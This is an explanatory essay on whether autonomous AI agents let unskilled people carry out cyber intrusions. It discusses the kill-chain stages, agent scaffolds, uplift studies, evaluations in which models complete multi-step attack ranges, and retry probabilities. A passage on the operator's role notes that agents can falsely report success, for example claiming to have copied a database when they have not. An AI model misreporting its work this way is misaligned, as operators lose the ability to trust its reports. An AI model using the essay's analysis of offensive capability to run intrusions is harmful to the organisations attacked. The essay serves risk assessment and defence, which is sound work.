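# Autonomous AI agents and the skill barrier between knowing how to do harm and doing it

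## What operational skill is, and what agents add to chat

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, observes the results and continues towards a goal. Public sources describe many harmful acts in some detail, yet very few readers commit them. One common explanation is that carrying out an operation is much harder than knowing how it works. Chat assistants, which answer questions and write code, made the knowledge easier to get. Agents may also supply the ability to act on it, so that an unskilled person could cause harm that used to require skill. Most of the evidence for this comes from computer intrusion.

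Replacing the operating system on an old laptop is a harmless case of the same difference. The instructions fit on a page, but the laptop may not start from the memory stick, the installer may not find the disk, or the wireless card may stop working afterwards. Someone who has done the job before can quickly guess the cause and try something else. A beginner searches for the error message, finds conflicting answers and often gives up. The beginner has the knowledge but lacks operational skill, which is the ability to turn knowledge into a finished operation. The distance between knowledge and operational skill is the operational-skill gap. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the term "execution gap" for something similar in terrorism, and argues that it still limits how severe AI-assisted attacks can be, even though AI has made planning easier.

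### Planning, tooling, troubleshooting and persistence

Operational skill has four parts. One is planning, which is harder to learn from a book than it looks because plans change as the work goes on. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Their paper, *Beyond Automation*, contrasts this work with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player looks for a hidden piece of text and knows at once whether an attempt has worked. A penetration tester has no such signal and has to choose which weaknesses to look into, decide when to drop one, and judge whether the evidence proves anything. A password found along the way may confirm one weakness and open a route to others that nobody had planned for.

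Tooling means choosing the right program for a job and using it correctly. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down, and small mistakes can have serious consequences. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 capture-the-flag challenges, and the model solved 11. Many of its failures came from wrong options or invented parameters, and these errors did the most damage in tasks with many steps.

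Troubleshooting is a separate ability that early agents lacked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) reported tests in which agents typically either solved a challenge on the first try or failed to debug and change strategy after an error.

Persistence here means carrying on through failure, for hours or for months. (Security specialists also use the word for malicious software's ability to survive a restart.) *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) describes well-resourced groups that attempt one intrusion after another over several years and adjust after each attempt.

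### Where an intrusion needs each of them

The same paper, by three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, introduced the standard account of how an intrusion unfolds. They divided an intrusion into seven stages and called the sequence a "kill chain", a term from US military targeting doctrine. It is a chain because a failure at any one stage stops the whole operation.

Rodriguez and colleagues later estimated how much work each stage takes. Ten offensive-security experts at Google looked at thirteen major attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and SolarWinds, and estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each one without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the total.

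| Stage | What the intruder does | Average share of total effort | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Combines code that exploits a flaw with software for remote access | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets the result to the target, for example by email | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code through a software flaw or a deceived user | 10% | 4 |
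| Installation | Leaves software behind that keeps access open | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for directing the compromised machine | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves to other machines | 18% | 5 |

Reconnaissance draws mostly on planning, since the intruder has to decide which facts about a target are worth pursuing. Weaponization relies heavily on tooling. Delivery and exploitation call for troubleshooting when something goes wrong, such as when the target runs a different version of the software or a filter blocks the message. After that, the intruder needs all four parts at once. Hutchins and colleagues noted that the malware of advanced groups usually required manual control once the command channel was open, with a person reading what came back and choosing the next move. Lateral movement, which means going from one compromised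 machine to others inside the same network, is this kind of work.

SolarWinds alone inflates the last stage's share of the effort, which falls to 11% without it. The figures are also experts' estimates of how long each stage would take someone competent. They are a poor guide to where a beginner would get stuck, because a stage that takes an expert an afternoon may stop a novice altogether.

Every stage has to work, so the chances of success multiply. Suppose a beginner has an even chance of success at each of the seven stages. The chance of getting through all of them in a single pass is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Allowing three independent tries at each stage raises the chance per stage to 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 and the chance of finishing to 0.875⁷, or about 39%, without the beginner learning anything new. Real attempts are less likely to succeed than this, because they are not independent and each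 one may alert the defender. Hutchins and colleagues built their method of defence on the fact that intruders who reuse tools or infrastructure leave traces that defenders can recognise the next time. Still, a machine that keeps retrying could matter even if it were no more skilled than its user.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. Software around it turns that text into action through a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's programming agent, using the example of a request to add a diagram to a project's documentation.

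1. **Goal.** The software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the model.
2. **Action.** The model replies either with a final answer or with a request to use a tool. Here it asks for a command that displays the existing document.
3. **Observation.** The software runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model has already received.
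4. **Revision.** The model receives the longer text, including any error message, and produces its next step.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns a message to the user instead of another tool request. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The software that runs this loop is called the scaffold, or "harness". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes it as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails around a model. Much of the scaffold exists to deal with the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Long tasks exceed that limit, so scaffolds summarize the history or let the model keep notes in files. Some also let the model start sub-agents, which are copies that each do part of the task with a fresh memory.

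Anthropic measured how much several of these additions helped on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents browse the web. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter the output of its own tools raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. Sub-agents added 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The benefit of summaries depended on the model. With the same setup, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had for summarising, while Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The benefit of keeping notes also depended on the model when agents played Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, an older model had filled 31 files with notes, two of them near-duplicates, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three of the game's badges.

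Each part of operational skill thus has a counterpart in the agent's machinery. Codex has a tool for writing and updating a plan. The list of tools covers tooling, at least in principle. Feeding error messages back to the model makes troubleshooting possible, and the loop and the notes make persistence possible. But a model can have a loop and still have very little skill. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) ran Meta's Llama 3 models in a simple loop of this kind against a deliberately vulnerable Windows machine. Over 85 runs, the models found open services efficiently but failed at every attempt to exploit one. Anthropic's experience also suggests that skill can move from the scaffold into the model over time. Its engineers had built memory resets to stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing long tasks too early, but the resets became unnecessary with Opus 4.5. This shift helps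 unskilled users because they have less to build.

### What chat leaves to the person

With chat assistance, the user has to carry out each step and interpret the result. Someone trying to repair a laptop asks for a command, copies it, runs it, reads the error and decides what to type next. They have to notice that something went wrong, find the relevant line in a page of output, and suspect when the advice may be meant for a different machine. Even if the assistant's knowledge is excellent, the operation will still fail if the user's judgement does. An agent reads the error itself and tries again without waiting for the user to understand it.

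Patient beginners can narrow the difference between chat and agents by pasting every error back into the chat, so the two are less distinct than their names suggest. Yu and colleagues describe four ways testers work with AI, in order of increasing autonomy: help with a local problem, delegation of a subtask, joint decisions, and delegation of a whole goal. Chat is close to the first, and a fully autonomous agent fits the last. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, writes that agents add three things to systems that only generate content: tool use, planning that carries over from step to step, and autonomous action.

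Even when an agent is highly autonomous, a person still has to choose the target and judge whether the agent's report of success is true. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, finds that AI tools lower the expertise an attack requires but that the attacker still needs access to the target, validation of results and operational judgement.

### Uplift, and what the early assessments found

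Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with AI than without it. The proper baseline is a person with a search engine, since attackers already have one. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases speed and scale. Only capability uplift bears directly on the skill barrier, because a criminal can use AI to send ten times as many fraudulent emails without becoming more skilled.

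A good design for measuring uplift compares experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and the AI alone, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does. The last group is easy to leave out, but it is important for studying agents. If the AI alone does better than novices using it, the novices are holding it back, and a more autonomous product would bring more uplift even if the model didn't improve.

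In 2023 and 2024, developers and security agencies mostly described the help AI gave attackers as incremental. In February 2024, OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* that it had closed accounts linked to five state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its services for research, translation, basic coding and drafting messages probably meant for phishing. OpenAI said this was consistent with earlier tests of its GPT-4 model, which had found "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI already offered.

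In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast more specifically how much AI would help each type of attacker at each stage of an attack over two years. It expected novices to get significant uplift in phishing and other deception, from a low base, and moderate uplift in malware and exploits. In lateral movement, it expected no uplift for novices and minimal uplift for skilled groups. The NCSC reasoned that the harder stages would still rely on human expertise, so only attackers who already had it would benefit. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Study*, the centre's head, Lindy Cameron, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary". Even so, the NCSC judged that AI was making it easier for novices to gain access and gather information, and that capable groups would almost certainly sell AI-enabled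 tools to anyone willing to pay.

Meta ran the experiment from this period that tested novices directly. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 employees, half of them offensive-security experts and half technical staff from other fields. Each spent an hour on a simulated attack using ordinary search engines, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 as a chat assistant. With the assistant, novices completed 22% more phases and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. No novice finished every phase in either hour. The study could have detected only a large effect, and because the order was fixed, participants had already practised before they got the AI. The results do rule out the idea that a 2024 chatbot turned novices like these into competent attackers within an hour.

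Official language has since changed. In a later assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would enable a wider range of actors to break into computer systems. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement published in June 2026 by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, said that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and spoke of change within months. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) wrote that attackers already use AI in ways that make sophisticated attacks easier for less skilled people. These bodies are well informed, but they published their judgements without measurements and did not distinguish agents from chat.

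### Two gaps that can move in opposite directions

Talk of AI "closing the skill gap" conflates two gaps. The absolute gap is the difference between what an unskilled person can do and what causing a given harm requires. The relative gap is the difference between what an unskilled person and a skilled one can do when both use the same AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability is measured in points and a certain harm requires 50.

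| | Unskilled person | Skilled person | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 60 | 40 | – |
| Chat assistance | 20 | 75 | 30 | 55 |
| Agent | 55 | 120 | 0 | 65 |

When both people move from chat to an agent, the unskilled person gains 35 points and crosses the threshold, so the absolute gap closes. The skilled person gains 45, so the relative gap widens from 55 to 65. AI therefore favours experts, but it also increases the number of people able to do the harm. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) makes both points in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, observing that AI systems perform better when skilled people use them yet increasingly need only minimal prompting.

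The absolute gap depends on the particular harm. If a harm requires 100 points, the unskilled person is still 45 short with an agent, while the skilled person, who was 25 short with chat, can now cause it. The relative gap depends on how it is measured. Here it widens in points but shrinks as a ratio, with the skilled person going from nearly four times the novice's capability to a little over twice. A study that reports only one of these figures can therefore suggest either that agents widen the gap or that they narrow it, depending on which figure it reports.

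People who accept these definitions still disagree about what agents change. Some think agents supply the missing skill, so that unskilled people can finish operations they would previously have failed at. Others think agents mainly help people who are already skilled, because directing an agent and catching its mistakes also takes expertise. A third group thinks skill was never the main barrier, and that most people who could learn to do such harm lack the motive, the access or the willingness to risk prison.

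## The case that agents supply the missing skill

People who hold this view see agents as the latest stage in a long separation of skill from ability. In a July 2026 essay, Bruce Schneier argues that the two words meant the same thing for most of human history, until computers let one person use what another had worked out.

### Ability without skill

In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Bruce Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but he uses it to show that breaking into systems and causing damage required skill. The hackers mocked as "script kiddies" had very little skill and ran attack tools that other people had written. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier was already describing this process in his 2000 book *Secrets and Lies*. A review of it, *Bruce Schneier's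 book Secrets and Lies*, notes that once one clever person has found a weakness, anyone else can exploit it.

A script contains the skill its author had when writing it, and it often fails when the target differs from what the author expected. An agent can write a new script for the machine it has found. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They write that script kiddies could not exploit even known flaws without code from more skilled programmers, whereas Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, now produces and runs such code on request.

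RAND's own results changed quickly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots from August 2025 helped people solve a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours to work on them. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only to get around processes that had hung. The researchers ran the agent themselves, so the claim that novices could get the same results is an inference from how little the prompts required of the user.

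### Norms that come with training

Schneier's second claim is that AI can give dangerous skills to people who may have less moral restraint than trained professionals. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where to place explosives, but they rarely use that knowledge to do harm. He credits their long training, which teaches a moral code along with the skill. Someone who gets the same ability from an AI system has had no such training and often belongs to no profession whose rules they might respect. He expects developers' guardrails to help only for a while, because people will share unrestricted open models much as script kiddies shared hacking tools.

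Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that ability and the motive to kill may be negatively correlated. A person capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. AI would break the correlation by giving the same capability to a "disturbed loner" who has none of these. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that teachers also screen people out, because they tend to fail students they consider dangerous. Training may therefore change people, deter them or screen them out, but an agent's user skips it.

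The argument applies better to medicine than to hacking, because agents can remove a moral filter only where one existed. Hackers can teach themselves and break into a system without approval from any licensing body, and the state-backed groups whose accounts OpenAI closed in 2024 had skills but no norm against attacking foreigners.

A more general objection is that motive matters more than skill or norms. Another reader of the blog wrote that anyone who wants to kill can already find a way, and that people are safe mainly because treating each other well is more rewarding. Amodei calls a version of this the best objection to his argument. In that version, even if AI makes biological attacks feasible, the people it helps most may not want to carry them out, or may lack the patience for a process that takes months. He replies that motives can change, that ideological terrorists have shown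 plenty of patience, and that the motive "only has to materialize once". He also argues that his case holds even though many terrorists are fairly well educated. If an attack demands high ability, those who succeed will have it, whatever the ability of others with the same motive.

That reply is strongest for catastrophes, where a single case is enough. For ordinary crime, its force depends on how many people have the motive and lack only the skill, and Amodei doesn't estimate that number. An agent does weaken the point about patience, since the user no longer has to follow every step.

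### What the agencies and Anthropic claim

Schneier was responding to the statement that the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published on 22 June 2026. He described it as a warning about AI models' ability to hack into systems autonomously, but the statement mentions neither agents nor autonomy. Besides the line about lower barriers, the agency heads wrote that attacks were becoming faster and more complex, and that defenders had less and less time between a flaw's discovery and its first use by an attacker. New Zealand's NCSC came a little closer to Schneier's reading in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), which linked the warning to AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale".

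The agencies were writing for company boards and recommended familiar measures such as faster patching and tighter access controls. Their statement doesn't explain the mechanism, and being able to exploit vulnerabilities sooner would help skilled attackers at least as much as beginners.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic's investigators wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. They based this on operations they had disrupted since December 2025, run by people ranging from a lone hacktivist to state spies. In their judgement, several of these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators and specialist knowledge a year earlier. They added that anyone can now get much of the scaffolding by downloading free attack frameworks, and that investigators can no longer infer who is behind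 an operation from its sophistication.

Labour and tooling are only part of what a skilled attacker has. An agent greatly helps a competent criminal who used to lack colleagues and custom software, but that criminal was already skilled. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, and the first two are closer to throughput uplift than to capability uplift. The company also chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. Even so, it states the stronger conclusion in one of its headings: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

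### How an agent replaces each part

The stronger conclusion holds only if agents can take over all four parts of operational skill. When an agent does the planning, the user only has to supply a goal. In most of the operations Anthropic described, agents carried out or coordinated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Test results also suggest that agents can take over this work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, with 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

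Tooling is the easiest part to hand over to an agent, because it can run common programs and write a new one when nothing suitable exists. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at the evaluation organisation METR read transcripts of failed attempts by an old version of GPT-4 and a newer model, and found that the newer one used tools much better.

In the same transcripts, the newer model was better at troubleshooting and adapted to its mistakes, while the old one had tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. Amodei, writing about biology, compares an AI that helps someone through a difficult process to technical support guiding a customer over the telephone. In computing, an agent is more like a technician who has taken control of the customer's machine. The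 customer no longer has to describe the problem accurately, which is often the hardest part for a beginner.

Agents let users buy persistence. Language models process text in units called tokens, and developers charge by the token, so a token budget limits how long an agent can keep working. AISI found that larger budgets substantially raised success on its cyber tasks, and that newer models made better use of the extra tokens. In software engineering tests, AISI reported a gain of about 25% when the budget rose from one million tokens to ten million. A beginner who would once have given up out of boredom or discouragement can now pay for an agent to keep trying unattended.

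### The arithmetic of a ten-step operation

The chances of success at each step multiply, as they did across the seven stages of an intrusion. If an agent succeeds at each of ten steps with probability *p* per try, and can make *r* independent tries at each, its chance of finishing is [1 − (1 − *p*)ʳ]¹⁰, or *p*¹⁰ with a single try. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the same formula for agents in general.

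| Chance of success per try | Whole operation, one try per step | Whole operation, three independent tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 52% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |

In the first row, three tries raise the chance of success at each step from 60% to 93.6%, so an agent that is mediocre at every step can complete more than half of its operations by trying again. People who hold this view think persistence matters so much because it can substitute for skill that neither the user nor the agent has.

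Making each step more reliable has an equally large effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that a model with probability *p* of completing each step has even odds of completing ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p* steps in a row. That is about 7 steps when *p* is 90% and 69 when it is 99%. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. If all the steps were equally hard, this improvement would require success per step to rise only from about 96.3% to 98.4%.

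Sinha and colleagues also found that language models had something like an operational-skill gap of their own. They asked models to do a simple task, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and gave them the plan and all the facts. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but without room to reason before answering, even the best model in the main experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models that reasoned first did far better, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. By 2025, some models had largely closed the gap on this artificial task.

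### Where the arithmetic is too generous

The 52% and 99% figures hold only if the tries are independent, and an agent that fails once often fails again for the same reason. METR runs its agents several times on each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of those data in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets. If the runs had been independent, that share would have been about 60%.

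*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding and repairing security flaws in real software, and its results give a clearer picture of how much retries help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 64.2% of the time on a single try and solved 72.8% of the tasks within four tries, compared with about 98% if the tries had been independent. It passed all four attempts on 138 of the 250 tasks and none on 68, though some of those 68 may reflect refusals, which the benchmark counts as failures. If the ten steps of an operation behaved like these tasks, four tries per step would raise the chance of finishing from 1.2% to only 4.2%, rather than the 85% expected from independent tries.

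Correlation between different steps helps the attacker. *Grounded Scaling* points out that when failures cluster in bad sessions, an agent can complete many steps in a good session, so the whole chain succeeds more often than multiplying the steps' success rates suggests. In the extreme case, an agent might succeed at every step on 60% of networks and at none on the rest. With one try per step, it would complete the chain 60% of the time, far above the 0.6% in the table, and retries would not help.

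Success rates from short tests may also overstate how well agents do in long operations. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao asked for twice as many steps, and each time accuracy fell on the first steps, even though these were the same in both versions. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, though models that reasoned first largely avoided this. It is unsettled whether agents become more likely to fail as a real task goes on. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human, but he concluded in 2026 that the risk falls as a task proceeds. Zhao shows that success rates plotted against task length cannot establish a falling risk, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

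Each attempt may also alert a defender. Suppose every attempt, whether it works or not, has a 5% chance of triggering a response that ends the operation. With up to three attempts per step, the chance of finishing falls from 52% to about 25% for the weaker agent and from 99% to about 56% for the stronger one. AISI's range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI says it cannot be sure Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

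A single hard step can limit a whole operation. If nine steps always work but the tenth works on only 20% of networks, however often the agent repeats it, the operation can succeed on only 20% of networks. This happened in milder form on AISI's second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI could learn little about its ability to attack the equipment. The later version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which suggests that a step that stops one model may not stop the next.

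An attacker who does not care who the victim is can also accept poor odds against each target. A 20% chance against each of ten unrelated targets gives about an 89% chance of at least one success. But if the targets share a defence that the agent cannot beat, as they may, adding more targets or more attackers with the same agent would not help. A reader of Schneier's blog made this point about script kiddies, saying that a defence that stops one of them stops them all.

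### What the view predicts

If agents supply the missing skill, they should complete whole intrusions in tests from instructions that a beginner could write, and adding expert advice to the prompt should help little. Completion rates should rise sharply when models get slightly better at each step. They should not fall much when the tests include defenders, at least those of ordinary organisations. Good scores on separate stages would be weak support, because the chances of success at each stage multiply, which can leave a low chance of completing the whole intrusion.

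If agents supply the missing skill, human studies should show novices with agents finishing operations that novices with chat assistance could not, and doing nearly as well as the agent does alone. Novices need not match experts, and experts could even gain more from agents, because the claim is about the absolute gap between what novices can do and what an operation requires. It would be strong evidence against the claim if novices kept failing at the same stages as before, or if they accepted an agent's mistaken reports of success.

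If agents supply the missing skill, investigators of real intrusions should increasingly find people with no security background behind operations that used to take a trained team. There should also be more attackers, provided that enough people already had the motive and the access. Newcomers succeeding at intrusions they could not have carried out before would be better evidence than a rise in attacks, which could also come from skilled groups using agents to attack more often.

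## The case that agents mainly strengthen skilled people

Agents could do most of the work in an intrusion and still help skilled attackers most. On this view, an agent multiplies its operator's existing skill, so an expert gains much more than a beginner. The argument is based on the tasks that the operator still has to do.

### What the operator still does

The operator has to choose the target. In extortion, that means finding an organisation that is weak enough to break into and likely to pay. An agent can rank candidates, but someone who has never run such a scheme may not know what to rank them by.

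The operator also has to notice false reports of success. An agent may report that it has copied a customer database when it has only found a set of sample records, and its later steps then build on that mistake. Suppose one report in five is false and an operation depends on five reports. If the operator believes them all, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the operator catches nine in ten false reports and has the agent redo the work properly, only one report in fifty is still false, and the chance rises to 0.98⁵, or 90%.

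When an agent gets stuck, someone has to redirect it. Agents struggle without clear feedback, and penetration testing often provides none. An expert can see that an agent is trying its tenth variation on one idea and tell it to try something else, while a beginner may see only that it is still running.

The operator also has to build the agent's scaffold and avoid arrest. Even a technically successful intrusion can lead to prison, so the operator needs to know what defenders record and what investigators can trace, including how any money moves.

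### What agents could not do in early 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published on 3 February, supported this view. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the report concluded that there were still few fully autonomous cyberattacks because AI systems could not reliably get through a long operation without human help. It described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of operational state and could not recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in.

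Operational state is the record of which machines an intruder controls, which passwords work and what has already failed. Scaffolds summarise this record during long operations. If a summary leaves out a working password, the agent may spend hours trying to get back into a machine it had already entered. A skilled operator would probably spot the mistake quickly, so such failures widen the gap between experts and beginners.

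Part of that judgement is now out of date, because agents can carry out long attack sequences reliably, at least on test networks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview has since completed AISI's 32-step range. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved the hardest range AISI has built, which contained no planted flaw, a newer result that the NCSC described on 1 December 2026 as "a significant step up in cyber capability". fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* adds that a model broke in on every run.

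The same report found that AI contributed most to the preparatory stages of attacks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That finding concerns what attackers did with AI, so better test results do not overturn it. Data from Anthropic show a similar pattern. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used its models to develop malware or other attack capabilities, but only 6.5% had used them for lateral movement. The models may have been too weak for lateral movement, the attackers may not have known how to use them for it, or Anthropic may have banned the accounts before they reached that stage.

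### Who the NCSC expects to gain most

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's NCSC judged that only highly capable states had the investment, training data and expertise to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and wrote that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". It expected novices to benefit too, but from a low base and only in opportunistic information gathering and disruptive operations. It expected much of that help to come from skilled criminals selling packaged AI tools as a service.

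In its annual review of November 2026, which looks ahead to 2028, the centre again puts states first. It names China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and calls it "almost certain" that AI will act as a force multiplier (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). In the chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), the centre judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency, which benefits people who already know how to attack.

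But the review also found that most successful attacks still relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen passwords and deception, according to Constantin. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects attacks to rise because AI can find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at scale. Neglected systems are generally easier to attack than well-kept ones. So even if states gain the most from AI, a much smaller gain could still be enough to turn some beginners into capable intruders.

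The 2025 assessment is also ageing. Its analysts warned that "technical surprise is likely", and fromIT reports that the NCSC told organisations in December 2026 that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The NCSC's own forecast that skilled people would have to stay involved dates from the same period.

### Larger, sum or product

Taken literally, the military term "force multiplier" describes one of three simple models of what a person and an agent can do together. Let *h* be the person's skill and *a* the agent's, measured on the same scale. The result could be the larger of the two, if whichever is better does the work; their sum, if the agent adds the same amount to anyone's ability; or their product, if the agent multiplies the person's skill. The table uses a novice with skill 1, an expert with skill 5 and an agent with skill 4.

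| Model | Novice with agent | Expert with agent | Novice's gain | Expert's gain | Difference between them | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1 | 5 | – | – | 4 | 5 |
| Larger of *h* and *a* | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| *h* + *a* | 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| *h* × *a* | 4 | 20 | 3 | 15 | 16 | 5 |

In these models, the gap between novice and expert depends on how the agent's skill combines with the user's. If only the larger skill counts, the difference shrinks from 4 points to 1, and the expert gains nothing from the agent. If the skills add, the difference stays at 4, but the ratio of expert to novice falls from 5 to 1.8. If they multiply, the difference grows to 16 and the ratio stays at 5. Only the last model fits the claim that agents mainly strengthen skilled people.

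The three models give nearly the same absolute gap for the novice, who ends up with 4, 5 or 4 points. Without an agent, the novice is 3 points short of a harm that requires 4, and all three models close that gap. A harm that requires 10 leaves the novice 6, 5 or 6 points short, and only the product model puts it within the expert's reach. The models therefore differ almost entirely in what they predict for experts, so the choice between them matters little to someone who mainly worries about beginners causing moderate harm.

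In the product model, skill gives the expert a head start. The expert reaches 10 points with an agent of skill 2, while the novice needs an agent of skill 10. The faster agents improve, the shorter the head start, and if they keep improving, any fixed harm eventually comes within the novice's reach. The exception is a novice with no skill at something the operation requires, because when *h* is zero, the product is zero however good the agent is. A person with skill 0.5 would get only 2 points from an agent that scores 4 when left alone, perhaps because they kept interrupting it or sent it after the wrong things.

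An experiment could tell the models apart by also testing the agent alone. If the larger skill decides the result, novices with the agent should match the agent alone, and experts should gain little or nothing from it. If skills add, everyone should do better than the agent alone. If they multiply, experts should do far better than the agent alone, while novices should match it or do worse.

Which model applies may change as agents take over more of the work. The expert's lead can grow as agents improve, then vanish when the agent takes over the last human step. Suppose an agent does nine steps of a ten-step operation, each with a 90% chance of success, and a person does the tenth, at which a novice succeeds 10% of the time and an expert 80%. The novice then completes the operation about 4% of the time and the expert 31%. If the agent's success rate on each of its steps improves to 99%, the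 novice succeeds 9% of the time and the expert 73%. The expert is still eight times as likely to succeed, as in the product model, but gains far more percentage points. Once the agent can also do the tenth step with 99% reliability, both people succeed about 90% of the time, because the larger skill, now the agent's, decides the result.

These calculations hold the required skill fixed, but defenders have AI too and could raise it. In its annual review, the NCSC predicts that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems and can change them, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. But David Chismon, one of the centre's technology chiefs, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, according to the same article. If a harm came to require 10 points instead of 5 while agents improved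 from 4 to 8, then under the product model the novice would be 2 points short instead of 1. The expert would have 40 points, far more than required. Better defence could therefore shut out beginners while doing little to stop skilled attackers who have the same agents.

### Is orchestration the new skill?

In a different version of the argument, Guru and colleagues say the line between low-risk and high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". Orchestration here means connecting an agent's tools, dividing up the tasks and deciding what the agent should do with each result, so that it can carry an operation from one stage to the next.

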